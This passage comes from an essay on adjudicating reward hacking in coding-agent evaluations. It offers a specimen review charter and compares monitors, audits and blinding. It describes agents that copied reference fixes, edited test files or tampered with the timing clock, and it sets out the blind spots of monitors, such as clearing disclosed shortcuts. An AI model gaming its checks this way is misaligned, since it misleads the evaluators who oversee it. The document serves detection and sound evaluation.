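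The charter also lists the evidence in each dossier and states which gaps make a case impossible to assess. PARAGON-HF shows why this matters, since rejecting a case over a missing document is also a ruling. An adjudicator should be able to ask for more evidence before deciding. Blinding (hiding facts that could bias a ruling) needs its own entry so that whoever does it knows exactly what to remove.

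Workflow and tie-break rules can decide cases, even though they look clerical. A two-to-one vote confirms an event under majority voting but not under a unanimity rule, so anyone who chooses between the two rules after seeing the votes is also choosing the ruling.

The remaining entries let outsiders check the work. Re-reviewing a sample shows whether the committee's standard has drifted, and dated amendments show when the rule changed. Under FDA guidance reproduced on the statistics blog On Biostatistics, an audit that finds faulty adjudication can lead to new rulings on the same cases. Because the audit could also be biased, under the guidance it should follow procedures agreed beforehand. These checks require records, which trials have been poor at publishing. Rooney cites a 2009 review of 314 trials, of which only about a third reported how their committees worked.

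### A specimen charter for an agent evaluation

The entries below are for an invented evaluation in which four agents each attempt 150 programming tasks five times, for a total of 3,000 runs. The numbers are reasonable starting points, and an evaluator should adjust them to the stakes and the budget.

1. Purpose: the committee decides which surface passes are legitimate successes, so that the evaluator can estimate each agent's success rate. It records conduct separately and does not advise on whether a model is safe to release.
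2. Members: three software engineers who could do the tasks themselves, one of whom chairs. None works for or owns shares in a developer whose model is being tested, and nobody rules on a task they wrote. All three declare their interests before seeing a run. A named substitute steps in if someone leaves, and the coordinator, who prepares the dossiers and has no vote, files the reason.
3. Definitions: version 1.0 of the legitimacy rule, with a one-page sheet for each task recording the purpose and limits that the rule requires.
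4. Cases: every surface pass that the monitor flags, and a random 10% of the others. The adjudicators also check 50 random failed runs for correct work that the scorer rejected. If they find a fault in the scorer, the evaluator rescores that task for all four agents.
5. Evidence: the instructions, the task sheet, the transcript, the submitted work, the scorer's log, a record of network connections, and the result of scoring the work again in a clean environment. Adjudicators need at least the tool calls with their outputs, the submitted work and the scorer's log. They do not need the agent's written reasoning, which some developers withhold.
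6. Blinding: the coordinator removes the names of the model and its developer, the agent's other results and the monitor's verdict. Adjudicators note any run where they think they recognise the model.
7. Workflow: two adjudicators, chosen at random, rule separately within five working days. Each cites the steps in the transcript that support the ruling. If they agree, the ruling is final.
8. Disagreement: the third adjudicator rules without seeing the first two rulings, and the majority decides. If all three differ, they meet once. If there is still no majority, the run is not settled.
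9. Missing evidence: an adjudicator may ask for further records or another scoring. If the minimum evidence is still missing after ten working days, the run is not settled, and the coordinator records why. A gap never counts as evidence for or against the agent.
10. Training and re-review: before starting, all three adjudicators rule on 20 practice runs and discuss their differences. The coordinator later puts a random 10% of decided runs back in the queue, unmarked. Any run that gets a different ruling the second time goes to all three adjudicators. If this happens to more than one in ten, they stop and find out why.
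11. Amendments: the committee can amend the rule by the procedure in the next part of this section. The headline result uses the last version it adopted before anyone matched rulings to agents.
12. Freeze and records: after the last ruling, the coordinator freezes the file and leaves a dated copy with someone outside the organisation. Only then does an analyst match the rulings to the agents. The evaluator publishes every version of the charter, along with the votes, reasons and dates for each run.

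Entries 8 and 9 depart from clinical practice by letting a run stay unsettled. Seltzer and colleagues want adjudicators who can reach a decision even on minimal evidence, because every case that nobody can assess weakens the trial's conclusion. But the FDA's reviewers of PARAGON-HF wrote that a yes-or-no ruling "wastes information", and they were considering partial credit for events with weaker evidence. In agent evaluation, forced verdicts would hide which judgments were contested, and an evaluator needs to know that to show how far a score depends on them. Adjudicators might use "not settled" to avoid hard cases, so they must give a specific reason for it.

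The members should sign the charter before the first run starts, because an automatic scorer returns scores within minutes and somebody on the team will look at them. This makes timing harder than in a drug trial, where the comparison between treatments can stay hidden for years. Anyone who has seen the scores for each agent should stay out of the rulings and any decision to amend the rule.

### Amending the rule when agents find a new shortcut

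Even a careful charter will miss something. Few people writing one for SWE-Bench Pro would have thought to mention forged software components. A rule based on each task's limits handles many such surprises because it doesn't depend on a list of known hacks. But sometimes the task sheet doesn't cover a method, or its wording leads to a verdict that no adjudicator can defend.

Keeping the original rule regardless would be consistent, but the score might then include passes that every reviewer regards as hacks. Changing it informally would let the evaluator adjust the score one case at a time. The specimen charter uses this procedure instead:

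1. An adjudicator describes the behaviour in general terms, leaving out the run and any guess about the model.
2. The committee drafts a rule for that behaviour, justifies it by the task's stated purpose, and adds an example of a run that the rule would disqualify and one that it would not. If a majority approves, the rule gets a date and a new version number.
3. The coordinator searches every surface pass for the behaviour, including passes that the monitor never flagged and passes that the committee has already accepted.
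4. Adjudicators rule again on every affected run. The earlier rulings stay on file.
5. The evaluator reports the result under version 1.0 and under the final version, with the number of rulings that changed for each agent. If there were several amendments, the evaluator gives the effect of each, since two large effects can cancel out.

The search in step 3 is easy to skip, but skipping it is unfair because the committee would then apply the new rule only to later reviews. An agent whose runs were reviewed late would face a stricter standard than one whose runs were reviewed early.

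Suppose one agent has 300 legitimate successes in 750 runs (40%) under version 1.0 and another has 285 (38%). The committee then disallows a newly discovered use of leftover files, which removes 30 of the first agent's successes and three of the second's. If disqualified runs count as failures, the first agent falls to 36% and the second to 37.6%, so the second now ranks higher. A reader who saw only one of these results would not know that the ranking depended on a single decision about leftover files.

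Amendments are ordinary in clinical trials. PARAGON-HF's protocol, the plan for the whole trial, had four dated amendments. One raised the recruitment target from 4,300 patients to 4,600 when 1,508 had already joined. The last came more than three years before the final patient visit. When the evidence in a case changes after the ruling, Applied Clinical Trials recommends replacing the old ruling with a new one. When the rule changes, adjudicators should keep both rulings, because the old one was correct under the rule in force at the time.

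One objection is that evaluators can still choose their result, because they decide which behaviours deserve an amendment. Hiding the model's name gives limited protection, because one model may account for nearly all uses of a shortcut and an experienced adjudicator may recognise the model from it. A developer testing its own model also has a reason to find the model's new methods acceptable.

The objection is partly right. The procedure does stop an evaluator from trying several rules and publishing the most flattering result, because the charter specifies in advance which version supplies the headline. If someone proposes a change after rulings have been matched to agents, the evaluator can report its effect only as an extra analysis. The FDA treated the later analyses of PARAGON-HF similarly, as supporting evidence less rigorous than a planned result. The evaluator always reports the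 version 1.0 result, so readers can see how the amendments changed it.

The procedure can't show the effect of an amendment that nobody proposed. A committee could choose not to address a convenient shortcut, and the two published results would agree. Publishing the transcripts helps because outsiders can apply their own rules and recount. If the developer runs the evaluation, it would be sensible to give an outside member the right to force a vote.

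### When a full committee is not worth its cost

Committees are expensive, and in many trials they change little. Wandel and colleagues found that central rulings did not alter the results overall in their seven trials of 46,691 patients, and they cite an estimate of more than £2,000 for each event a committee corrects. Novartis sponsored all seven trials and employs several of the researchers, but other evidence supports their finding. The FDA's briefing cites a review of 47 trials that found no significant difference between the effects estimated from blinded investigators' assessments and those estimated from committees' rulings. Seltzer and colleagues advise against using a committee for the main cardiovascular outcomes when heart specialists run a blinded trial. Held (2018) notes in *When do we need clinical endpoint adjudication in clinical trials?* that researchers have done little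 to compare the different ways of adjudicating.

This evidence transfers poorly to agents. Investigators who don't know which drug a patient received will make similar mistakes in both groups, so those mistakes do little harm to the comparison. But a scorer's mistakes depend on how each agent behaves, and Luo and colleagues found that some models hack far more than others, so the errors don't cancel. Drug trials also mostly need the difference between two groups, whereas a time horizon is a claim about how much a single agent can do. An automatic scorer is closer to the cases where Seltzer and colleagues do recommend a committee or suggest considering one, such as trials whose investigators lack the relevant expertise or know who received the drug.

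Some evaluations can do without an adjudication charter. If disqualifying every flagged pass would leave the decision unchanged, rulings on individual runs add little, as long as the search for suspect runs was thorough. In OWE-Bench, for example, the exploits changed no model's rank. A developer that is only debugging its tasks can also rely on its own staff, much as Seltzer and colleagues accept internal adjudication in early trials.

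The workload is easy to estimate beforehand. Suppose the specimen evaluation produced 1,200 surface passes and the monitor flagged 150. If the committee reviewed those and 10% of the rest, it would have 255 passes to rule on. Two adjudicators who each spent half an hour on every pass would need 255 hours in total, not counting time for disagreements or re-reviews.

An evaluator who doesn't have the resources for that can cut the number of cases or the number of readers. Seltzer and colleagues suggest ruling automatically on a reported heart attack when the database already shows both the symptoms and the blood markers, and sending less complete cases to the committee. The equivalent for agents is a run whose records show that the agent downloaded the reference solution and submitted it word for word. Rooney's scaled-down option is a single reviewer from outside the study team, which gives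 up the chance to discuss disagreements. Having a second person judge a random sample of the same runs would at least show how often the two disagree. A single reviewer needs a signed charter as much as a committee does, because there are no colleagues to notice if the standard shifts.

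## Finding the runs that need review

A committee can rule only on the runs it receives, and an evaluation can produce too many for anyone to read in full. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, collected 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting 71 security puzzles, and many were longer than 10,000 words. If every transcript were 10,000 words long, one person would need about two years to read them all full-time. Evaluators therefore use automatic searches to choose which runs people will read.

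The two standard measures of a search are recall, the share of all hacks that it finds, and precision, the share of flagged runs that are hacks. Low precision wastes reviewers' time, but they can correct each false alarm as they read. Low recall does more damage, because the missed hacks stay in the score as successes. It is also harder to notice, because reading the flagged runs reveals the search's precision but not how many hacks it missed.

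### Simple checks

Keyword search takes the least effort. When METR collected hacks for MALT, it searched old transcripts for words such as "cheating", "hack", "exploit" and "patch". This finds only agents that describe what they are doing. It also returns many transcripts of honest work, since programmers write patches and security testers write exploits.

METR also investigated anomalous scores. If a program appears to run faster than the hardware allows, someone should review the run even if the transcript seems innocent. But this check misses hacks that produce ordinary scores, and a pass-or-fail result can hardly look implausible. For pass-or-fail tasks, evaluators can look for passes that came too easily. UK AISI checked for transcripts so short that the model must have guessed the answer or the scoring must have been broken, and found none.

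Two other checks look for changes to the test files and run the submitted code on hidden tests. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, compared both with language-model monitors. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, each in a folder that also contained test cases and the script for running them, so that cheating was easy. They hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. They flagged a run if the agent had changed the test files, if its solution passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, or if a language model considered its code a hack. A person then reviewed the flagged runs.

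The file check flagged six runs, all by Google's Gemini CLI, and all six passes were legitimate. In five, the agent had deleted the test files after its solution passed, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it had edited the testing script, but its solution was also correct under the original script. The check is still worth running because it takes almost no effort and a changed test file is easy to interpret. It can't catch an agent that copies an answer without changing the tests.

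The held-out tests flagged 14 submissions. Seven were hacks, three were heuristics (rough methods that work only on some inputs), and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or overlooked an unusual case. Three more heuristics, all by Anthropic's Claude Code on one problem, passed every test, including the held-out ones, because the tests for that problem covered too few situations. Held-out tests also cannot detect a copied solution that is correct, and such copying was the main problem on SWE-Bench Pro.

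### Language-model monitors

A monitor can look for all of these signs at once, and for others that nobody listed. In METR's basic version, a program cuts a long transcript into chunks and puts the opening messages before each one, so that the monitor always has the task description. The monitor gives a suspicion score from 0 to 10 with a reason, and people read the runs that score above a threshold.

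CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with monitors that flag too much, such as every internet search or every successful solution that differs from the expected one. Evaluators can then narrow the monitors' instructions as they read the false alarms. CAISI's monitors became considerably more reliable once it gave them the intended solutions. They also had trouble determining from a transcript whether a run had passed, so CAISI started including the result in their input. It combines scores from several models to reduce the effect of an occasional error by one of them.

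Combining models won't correct a mistake they all make. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) compared its three best monitors, each from a different developer, and found that their verdicts matched 90.9% of the time.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In METR's November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a monitor based on GPT-5 screened 385 runs and flagged 27. METR's reviewers read the 27 and confirmed 14 as hacks, a precision of 52%. On a test set of known hacks by other models, the same monitor had caught 95% at a similar false-alarm rate.

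METR marked the 14 runs, fewer than 4% of the total, as failures. This cut the model's estimated time horizon by more than a quarter, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes, and lowered the upper confidence limit from 10 hours to 6. The drop of about an hour was larger than the model's remaining lead over its predecessor, GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes.

METR also examined failed runs by an earlier version of the model to see whether the tasks were at fault. It identified seven problematic tasks, which either had ambiguous instructions or relied on abilities that the agent had not been given. The table gives the time horizon with and without those tasks, under both ways of counting the hacks. Brackets show the 95% confidence interval where METR published it.

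| | All tasks | Seven faulty tasks removed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 hacks counted as failures | 2h42m (1h15m–5h50m) | 3h28m |
| 14 hacks counted as successes | about 3h48m (upper limit 10h) | about 5h15m (2h–17h24m) |

METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models might soon be able to automate AI research or survive on their own outside human control. It considered even the highest figure in the table "far from concerning", so a better search for hacks would probably not have changed its conclusion. A missed hack would matter much more to someone using the same evaluation to measure progress since GPT-5.

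A precision of about half is respectable, but precision depends on how common hacks are. In METR's tests on MALT, the best monitor caught 87% of the hacks while flagging 5% of the clean runs, about as many false alarms as METR's staff could handle. Among 1,000 runs with 40 hacks, that monitor would find about 35 hacks and raise 48 false alarms. With only five hacks, it would find about four and raise about 50 false alarms. An evaluator whose model rarely hacks should therefore expect most flags to be wrong, which isn't by itself evidence that the monitor has got worse.

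### How monitors do on labelled runs

In EvilGenie, GPT-5 worked well as a monitor on the ordinary problems, with one false alarm and no known misses. It did worse on nine ambiguous problems whose tests rejected valid answers or required wrong ones, raising two false alarms and missing two hacks. EvilGenie gave its monitors only the problem and the submitted code, so they had no way of knowing when an agent had written wrong code to match a faulty test.

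These results cover only 12 hacks in 308 submissions, too few to rank the better monitors. Gabor and colleagues spot-checked some of the submissions that no method had flagged and assumed the rest were clean, so a hack that every method overlooked would not count as a miss. Contest problems are also short, and the paper cites other work in which monitors did substantially worse on larger software projects.

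Deshpande and colleagues' TRACE dataset is harder. It has 517 transcripts averaging 26 turns, of which 249 are clean. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, with instructions to make the hacks subtle, and three software engineers checked them. The best monitor, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45% when it read one transcript at a time and 63% when it could compare transcripts in a group.

Each of those detection rates is the average of two F1 scores, one for hacked runs and one for clean runs, rather than the share of hacks caught. F1 combines precision and recall. With TRACE's mix of runs, a monitor that called everything clean would score about 33%, so 45% looks rather poor. Claude Opus 4.5 had perfect precision on hacks, meaning that every transcript it flagged was a hack, but it missed so many hacks that it scored below GPT-5.2.

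The monitors did best on mechanical exploits, such as changed tests, and worst on hacks they could recognise only by understanding what the user wanted. They often cleared a run because the user in the transcript had accepted the result or because the agent had disclosed its shortcut. Under the legitimacy rule proposed earlier, neither fact makes a pass legitimate, and evaluators can state this in the monitor's instructions. The gain from comparing transcripts is also easy to get, since most evaluations already run each task several times.

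*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) put eleven public datasets into a common format and tested six models as monitors on 5,021 items from six of those datasets. The main metric was AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a random hack a higher suspicion score than a random clean run. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, scored 0.962.

But most of those items were short exchanges. Only MALT and TRACE consist of long runs with tools, and four of the stronger models had recall 25 to 28 percentage points lower on these two than on the rest. Quan and colleagues point out that the datasets also differ in other ways, including the kinds of hack and how people labelled them, so length may not be the cause. They also left out transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which removed 153 of the 572 they had taken from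 MALT. The best comparison of monitors therefore largely omits the runs that evaluators most need help with, which are the ones that take longest to read.

### Whether recall on known hacks predicts recall on new ones

METR's monitor found 14 hacks. If it caught 95% of the hacks, as it did on the test set, it missed about one, but if its recall on this model was 50%, it missed about 14. The list of flagged runs would look the same in both cases, so any estimate of the missed hacks depends on whether the test-set recall holds for this model.

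It is probably too high. A test set contains only hacks that somebody found, and the ones that nobody found are probably harder to detect. METR found the natural hacks in MALT partly with automatic classifiers, which favours hacks that a monitor can recognise. Even so, METR's monitors missed a few obvious hacks that it discovered in other ways. In one run, an agent tampered with the clock that timed its code, but a monitor based on o4-mini gave the run a suspicion score of zero and described the work as valid optimisation.

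Quan and colleagues tested transfer to unfamiliar hacks more directly by training a small model as a monitor. On new examples from the datasets it had trained on, its AUROC was 0.997. When they held out one dataset at a time and tested the model on it, the AUROC averaged 0.895, only slightly better than the 0.859 it scored without training. On one held-out dataset, training lowered the AUROC from 0.869 to 0.729, because the patterns the model had learned from familiar hacks were misleading there.

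This was a single small model, and METR's monitor should be less prone to the problem because it worked from written instructions without special training. Evaluators who refine those instructions by reading known hacks, as CAISI recommends, still run some of the same risk. A sensible check is to keep one family of hacks out of the refinement and test the monitor on it afterwards. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions improvements to its monitors, so the 2025 figures may understate what they can now catch. But new models will also find new hacks, which a test set can't contain.

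### Auditing the runs that nobody flagged

Reviewers can find out directly what a monitor missed by reading a random sample of the runs it cleared. CAISI correctly warns that spot checks can easily miss rare behaviour, but a random sample at least shows how much the monitor could have missed.

Suppose reviewers had read a random 60 of the 358 runs that METR's monitor did not flag and found no hacks. If a fraction *p* of the unflagged runs are hacks, the chance of finding none in *n* random runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The rule of three uses this value of *p* as an upper limit on the hack rate. For 60 runs the limit is 3/60, or 5%, which is about 18 of the 358. A more exact calculation, which allows for the reviewers having already read a sixth of the runs, gives about 15. Both limits are above the 14 hacks the monitor found, so the reviewers could not rule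 out that it had missed more hacks than it found.

Reviewers need 150 clean runs to lower the limit to 2% and 300 to lower it to 1%. Finding one hack among the 60 runs would raise the limit from 5% to about 8%. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every hack they read. If they would notice only four in five, 60 clean readings count as only about 48, and the limit is about 6%.

Evaluators can learn more from the same number of readings by sampling only surface passes, since a hack in a run that failed can't have raised the score. Agents often try hacks that don't work. CAISI found that attempts were much more common than successes across its benchmarks, and in EvilGenie, Claude Code sometimes hard-coded answers and still failed the visible tests. If half of the 358 unflagged runs had passed, the same 60 clean readings would put the upper bound on hidden hacks at about nine. A developer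 studying how its model behaves would want to sample the failures too.

The passes that most affect the estimate deserve extra attention. For a time horizon, these are usually passes on long tasks, where successes are few and each one counts for more. METR has found cheating among the apparent successes on its longest tasks. Auditors can read a larger share of the passes on long tasks, as long as they calculate a separate limit for each group of tasks and don't treat the whole sample as random.

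An audit that is big enough overall may still be too small for comparing agents. In the invented evaluation from the specimen charter, the monitor cleared 1,050 surface passes and the committee read 105 of them. If all 105 are clean, there are at most about 30 hidden hacks in the 3,000 runs, which would change the overall success rate by one percentage point. But with four agents, the committee has read only about 26 passes from each, so up to about 11% of any one agent's unflagged passes could still be hacks. One agent could account for nearly all the missed hacks. An evaluator who wants to rank the agents needs a larger sample from each, especially from those that are nearly tied.

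When an audit finds a hack, reviewers should disqualify that run, work out why the monitor missed it, and search every other pass for the same behaviour. They should then draw a new random sample, because the old one can't show whether the improved search works. Later analysis can use the audit's results to correct the score for hacks that remain undetected.

Automatic clearance is weak evidence that a run is benign. For example, MALT includes 8,229 runs that METR presumed benign without checking them by hand. Based on the runs it did check, METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong, or nearly 500 runs.

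### Failures that should have been passes

Reviewing only the passes can lower a score but never raise it. Some failures are spurious, meaning that the agent did the work, or could have done it, but a problem with the evaluation made it fail. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, one of METR's main task suites, that led to a 16% underestimate of Sonnet 4.5's performance. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the scorer accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers and underestimated Opus 4.5's performance by 17%.

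Refusals can have a similar effect. UK AISI noticed that about 30% of one model's transcripts were close to 800 messages long. In those runs, 95% of the model's messages were versions of an apology for not being able to comply. The scorer had recorded all these runs as failures, although the model had never tried the puzzles. UK AISI concluded that it could not say whether the model could solve tasks it hadn't attempted. A keyword search worked well here because the model repeated the same stock phrase.

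Comparing many runs can reveal faulty tasks. To find them in τ-Bench, Kirgis and colleagues first looked for tasks that almost no agent passed and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively badly. They then gave language models the transcripts of failed runs, along with the policy and the answer key, and asked whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. Measured against their own manual check, GPT-5 had a recall of 92% and a precision of 66%, and Sonnet 4.5 had 96% and 73%. Both models flagged many sound tasks, so they were useful for choosing which tasks to check but not for deciding which to remove. A team at Amazon had checked the same 50 tasks by hand, but agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on only 41.

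Reviewing only failed runs produces the opposite bias. METR, which removed its seven tasks after reading failed runs, calls this "a highly biased procedure". Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 tasks, but five tasks reject its correct work and another five accept its wrong work. The errors cancel, so 50% is the right score. A reviewer who reads only failures will find and remove the first five faulty tasks, which raises the score to 50 out of 95, or 52.6%. Removing all ten gives 45 out of 90, or 50%. Kirgis and colleagues also considered only failed runs in their automated search of τ-Bench, so some of the large rise in scores after they removed the faulty tasks may come from this bias.

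It is fairest to choose which tasks to check without looking at which agents passed them. If that takes too much work, reviewers should search passes and failures with similar care and check whether each run's score matches what the agent did. When they find a faulty task, they should repair or remove it for every agent, including those that passed. When METR removed seven tasks, the time horizons of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max both rose by about 28%, so the ratio between them stayed about the same.

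Reviewing failures as carefully as passes may mean reading a different number of each. The specimen charter specifies a review of 50 random failures out of the 1,800 in its invented evaluation. If all 50 are genuine, the rule of three still allows up to 6% of the failures, or 108 runs, to be spurious, which is far above the limit of about 30 hacks among the unflagged passes. Reviewers would have to read about 180 failures to lower the first limit to 30. Checking the 150 tasks may be a better use of the time, because each task accounts for 20 runs and one wrong answer key can invalidate all of them.

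## Choosing what reviewers see and what is hidden from them

Once the search has produced a list of runs, the coordinator decides what goes into each dossier. Reviewers need enough evidence to rule, but a run's files also contain details, such as the model's name, that can sway a ruling but are irrelevant to whether the agent earned the pass. The charter should list what the coordinator removes. The evidence for removing such details comes mostly from medicine, because published measurements of how much a model's name sways reviewers are hard to find.

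### What medical trials show about blinding

The most direct evidence comes from trials in which some assessors knew which patients had received the new treatment, others did not, and both judged the same outcome. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) combined 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes called for judgement, such as whether a wound had healed. An odds ratio compares the odds of failure in the two groups and is below 1 when the new treatment does better. For each trial, the researchers divided the unblinded assessors' odds ratio by the blinded assessors'. The pooled result was 0.64 (95% interval 0.43–0.96), so assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its benefit by 36% on average.

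Misjudging very few patients was enough to produce this bias. In the typical trial, reclassifying 3% of the patients would have removed it. Suppose blinded assessors find 20 failures among 100 treated patients and 30 among 100 controls, which gives an odds ratio of 0.58. An unblinded assessor who overlooks six of the 20 failures gets 0.38, so misjudging six of the 200 patients exaggerates the effect by about 35%. Estimates of an agent's ability can be just as sensitive to a few misjudged runs, as METR's 14 disqualified runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max showed.

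The unblinded assessors were lenient towards both groups, but more so towards the treated patients. Hróbjartsson and colleagues report that these assessors found 18% fewer failures than the blinded ones among control patients and 35% fewer among treated patients. A reviewer of agents could likewise distort a comparison by being lenient towards every model but a little more lenient towards a favourite.

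The bias can also favour the older treatment. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2014), in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes*, made a similar comparison for outcomes measured by how long they took to occur. In seven trials of new treatments against standard alternatives, the ratio was 0.73 (0.57–0.93). In four eye-infection trials that compared a new oral form of a drug with the older intravenous form, the ratio was 1.33 (0.98–1.82). This suggests that the unblinded assessors favoured the intravenous form, although the interval just includes 1, which would mean no bias. An evaluator therefore can't show reviewers the names and then rely on correcting for the average bias.

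Despite these results, Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment*, a 2016 review by Ndounga Diakou and colleagues, found that using a blinded central committee did not change trials' estimated treatment effects on average. Across 47 trials with 275,078 patients, the odds ratio based on the on-site assessors' judgements divided by the one based on the committee's was 1.00 (0.97–1.04). *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* reports a similar figure of 1.02 (0.95–1.10) for 14 stroke trials.

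The findings are compatible because Hróbjartsson and colleagues measured the effect of assessors knowing the treatment, while Ndounga Diakou and colleagues measured the effect of adding a committee. In 35 of the 47 trials, the on-site assessors didn't know the treatment either, so there was no bias from knowing it for the committee to remove.

In another ten trials, the on-site assessors knew the treatment, and the committee ruled only on events they had identified, so it could reject a reported event but not add one they had left out. The ratio in these trials was 1.11 (0.96–1.27). The committee worked from events found independently of the unblinded assessors in only two trials. Their ratio of 0.76 (0.48–1.12) points the same way as the result from the 21 trials, but two trials are too few to establish much. Hróbjartsson and colleagues had excluded trials in which committees reviewed unblinded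 clinicians' reports, partly because those committees often saw only the reported events.

Blinding therefore seems most worthwhile when the outcome depends on judgement and nobody has already judged it blind. Agent review is usually such a case, because the adjudicators are the first people to rule on the run. Blinding probably matters less for near-mechanical rulings, such as whether an agent submitted a downloaded solution word for word. In the 21 trials, the ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, though the difference may be due to chance.

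The ten trials also suggest that the coordinator should remove model names from the transcripts before the monitor reads them. If the monitor sees the names and is biased against one developer's models, it will send the committee more of those models' runs, and blinding the committee won't correct that.

### What could sway a reviewer of agent runs

A reviewer who has read that a model cheats may look harder for cheating in its runs. Hiding the model and its developer means removing their names from the agent's instructions, file paths and error messages as well as from the top of the file. The software around the model can identify it too. In the SWE-Bench Pro runs that Luo and colleagues examined, Anthropic's models used a program called Claude Code and OpenAI's used one called SWE-agent, so a reviewer who could tell the two programs apart would have known the developer. Converting every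 transcript to a common format removes most of these clues.

Reviewers who aren't told which model produced a run can't use what they know about that model's tricks. The coordinator can replace much of this knowledge with a checklist of tricks that any model has been seen using, which also ensures that reviewers look for the same things in every run. If the agents had different permissions, such as web access, the task sheet can state them.

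Knowing that a run passed could bias a reviewer toward either conclusion, because working code tends to look legitimate but a pass on a very hard task may arouse suspicion. Jain reports that in Cursor's audit of Opus 4.8 Max, the auditing model saw the problem and the full transcript but not whether the run had passed. It only had to classify whether the agent had retrieved the known answer. It found that the agent had copied the fix from the public web in 57% of the 731 runs and taken it from the project's history in 9%.

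The first of those figures is about 417 runs, but the auditor classed only about 400 successful runs as retrieving the fix. So it must also have found copying in some failed runs, where an auditor who knew the results might not have looked. The audit shows that hiding the verdicts is practical, but Cursor didn't report a comparison with an auditor who could see them, so it doesn't show whether hiding them changes the rulings. Jain also doesn't say whether the auditor knew which model it was judging, or whether people checked its work.

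Cursor's auditor didn't need the verdict because it only had to decide where the answer came from. An adjudicator also has to decide whether the pass depended on a suspect step, and the scorer's log is often the best evidence of that. The coordinator can withhold the log until the adjudicator has written down what the agent did, then release it for the ruling. This hides the verdict only if the batch includes failed runs, since reviewers would otherwise know that every run had passed. The 50 failed runs already due for checking under the specimen charter could go into the same batches.

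The monitor's flags are often mistaken. If METR's reviewers had deferred to their monitor, they would have disqualified nearly twice as many runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Mixing flagged and unflagged runs and deleting the scores is an easy way to hide the flags from reviewers. But reviewers then also lose the monitor's explanation, which might have saved them hours by pointing to one suspicious step among thousands. A compromise is to have the monitor list the few most suspicious steps in every run, including runs it cleared, without scores or reasons. Reviewers should still look beyond the listed steps, because the monitor may have missed the one that matters.

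Luo and colleagues show a second model judge the first judge's verdict only if the first judge rejected the pass. The second judge then also sees the reasons for the rejection and checks whether the evidence supports them. If the first judge accepted the pass, the second looks for a violation without seeing that verdict. Checking a cited step is much quicker than searching a whole transcript, but a judge who has just read an accusation may be inclined to accept it. A wrongly rejected pass may therefore be less likely to be corrected than a wrongly accepted one.

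Human adjudicators already rule separately under the specimen charter. This loses little, because they can compare evidence afterwards. If one reviewer had seen the other's answer before ruling, agreement statistics such as kappa would mean little.

It is harder to hide how much a ruling would move the headline figure, but the coordinator can withhold the running scores, the rankings, the human completion times and any threshold the developer hopes to stay under. Hróbjartsson's team took a similar precaution in their review, blanking out every passage, table and graph that compared the blinded and unblinded results before colleagues rated the design of each trial.

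An experienced engineer can still tell that a task would take a person days, and may know that a time horizon depends heavily on passing such tasks. Withholding the scores at least prevents the reviewer from working out which ruling would help which model. Without the scores, reviewers also can't choose to spend more time on the runs that matter most, but the coordinator can assign an extra reviewer to those runs without explaining why.

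### When reviewers can guess the model anyway

Sometimes the evidence reveals the identity that blinding was meant to hide. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which supposedly blinded assessors could identify the treatment, for example by seeing its ceramic material on an X-ray. A hack that only one model uses can identify that model in the same way. In EvilGenie, only Gemini CLI altered the test files, so a reviewer who had noticed the pattern could have named the agent from that alone. Writing style and preferred commands are less obvious clues, but reviewers who use these models every day may well recognise them.

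The coordinator could have a language model rewrite the agent's messages in a neutral style, but rewriting is unreliable. Terminal-Wrench is a dataset of command-line agents, some of which were instructed to hack. A model rewrote those agents' messages to remove explicit references to hacking. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, searched 3,632 of the rewritten transcripts for remaining signs of the instructions and flagged 34%, although they had tuned their search to flag too many. Removing a model's style is a different task, but it may be no easier. Rewriting can also change the evidence, so adjudicators should be able to request the original.

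The simplest way to test the blinding is to ask reviewers, after each ruling, which model they think produced the run. *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee*, an analysis of a stroke trial, gives the standard for two treatments: an assessor should not identify the correct treatment in significantly more than 50% of cases. If four models each produced a quarter of the runs, a reviewer guessing at random would get about 25 out of 100 right and would have less than a 5% chance of getting 33 or more.

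Real batches seldom contain the same number of runs from each agent. If 60% of the runs come from one agent, a reviewer who always names that agent will be right 60% of the time without recognising anything. To estimate how many guesses would be right by chance, an analyst can shuffle the reviewer's guesses among the runs many times and average the number that are correct.

Reviewers may guess the model's identity better than chance without having let it affect their rulings. Some may first decide that a run is a hack and then name the model with the worst reputation. The analyst should therefore look at the guesses for accepted and disqualified runs separately. If reviewers recognise a model even in runs they accepted, they are probably recognising its style or habits.

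A more direct test copies the design of the 21 trials. A second group of reviewers judges the same runs with the models' names visible, and the analyst compares how many of each model's passes the two groups disqualify. A large difference would be good evidence of bias. Finding no difference in a small sample would not justify dropping the blinding. Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn that such comparisons have too little statistical power.

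Each batch should contain runs from several models in random order. If a batch came from one model, a single clue would reveal which model produced every run in it. Reviewers may also become stricter as they gain experience, and if each model had its own batch, they would judge the last model most strictly.

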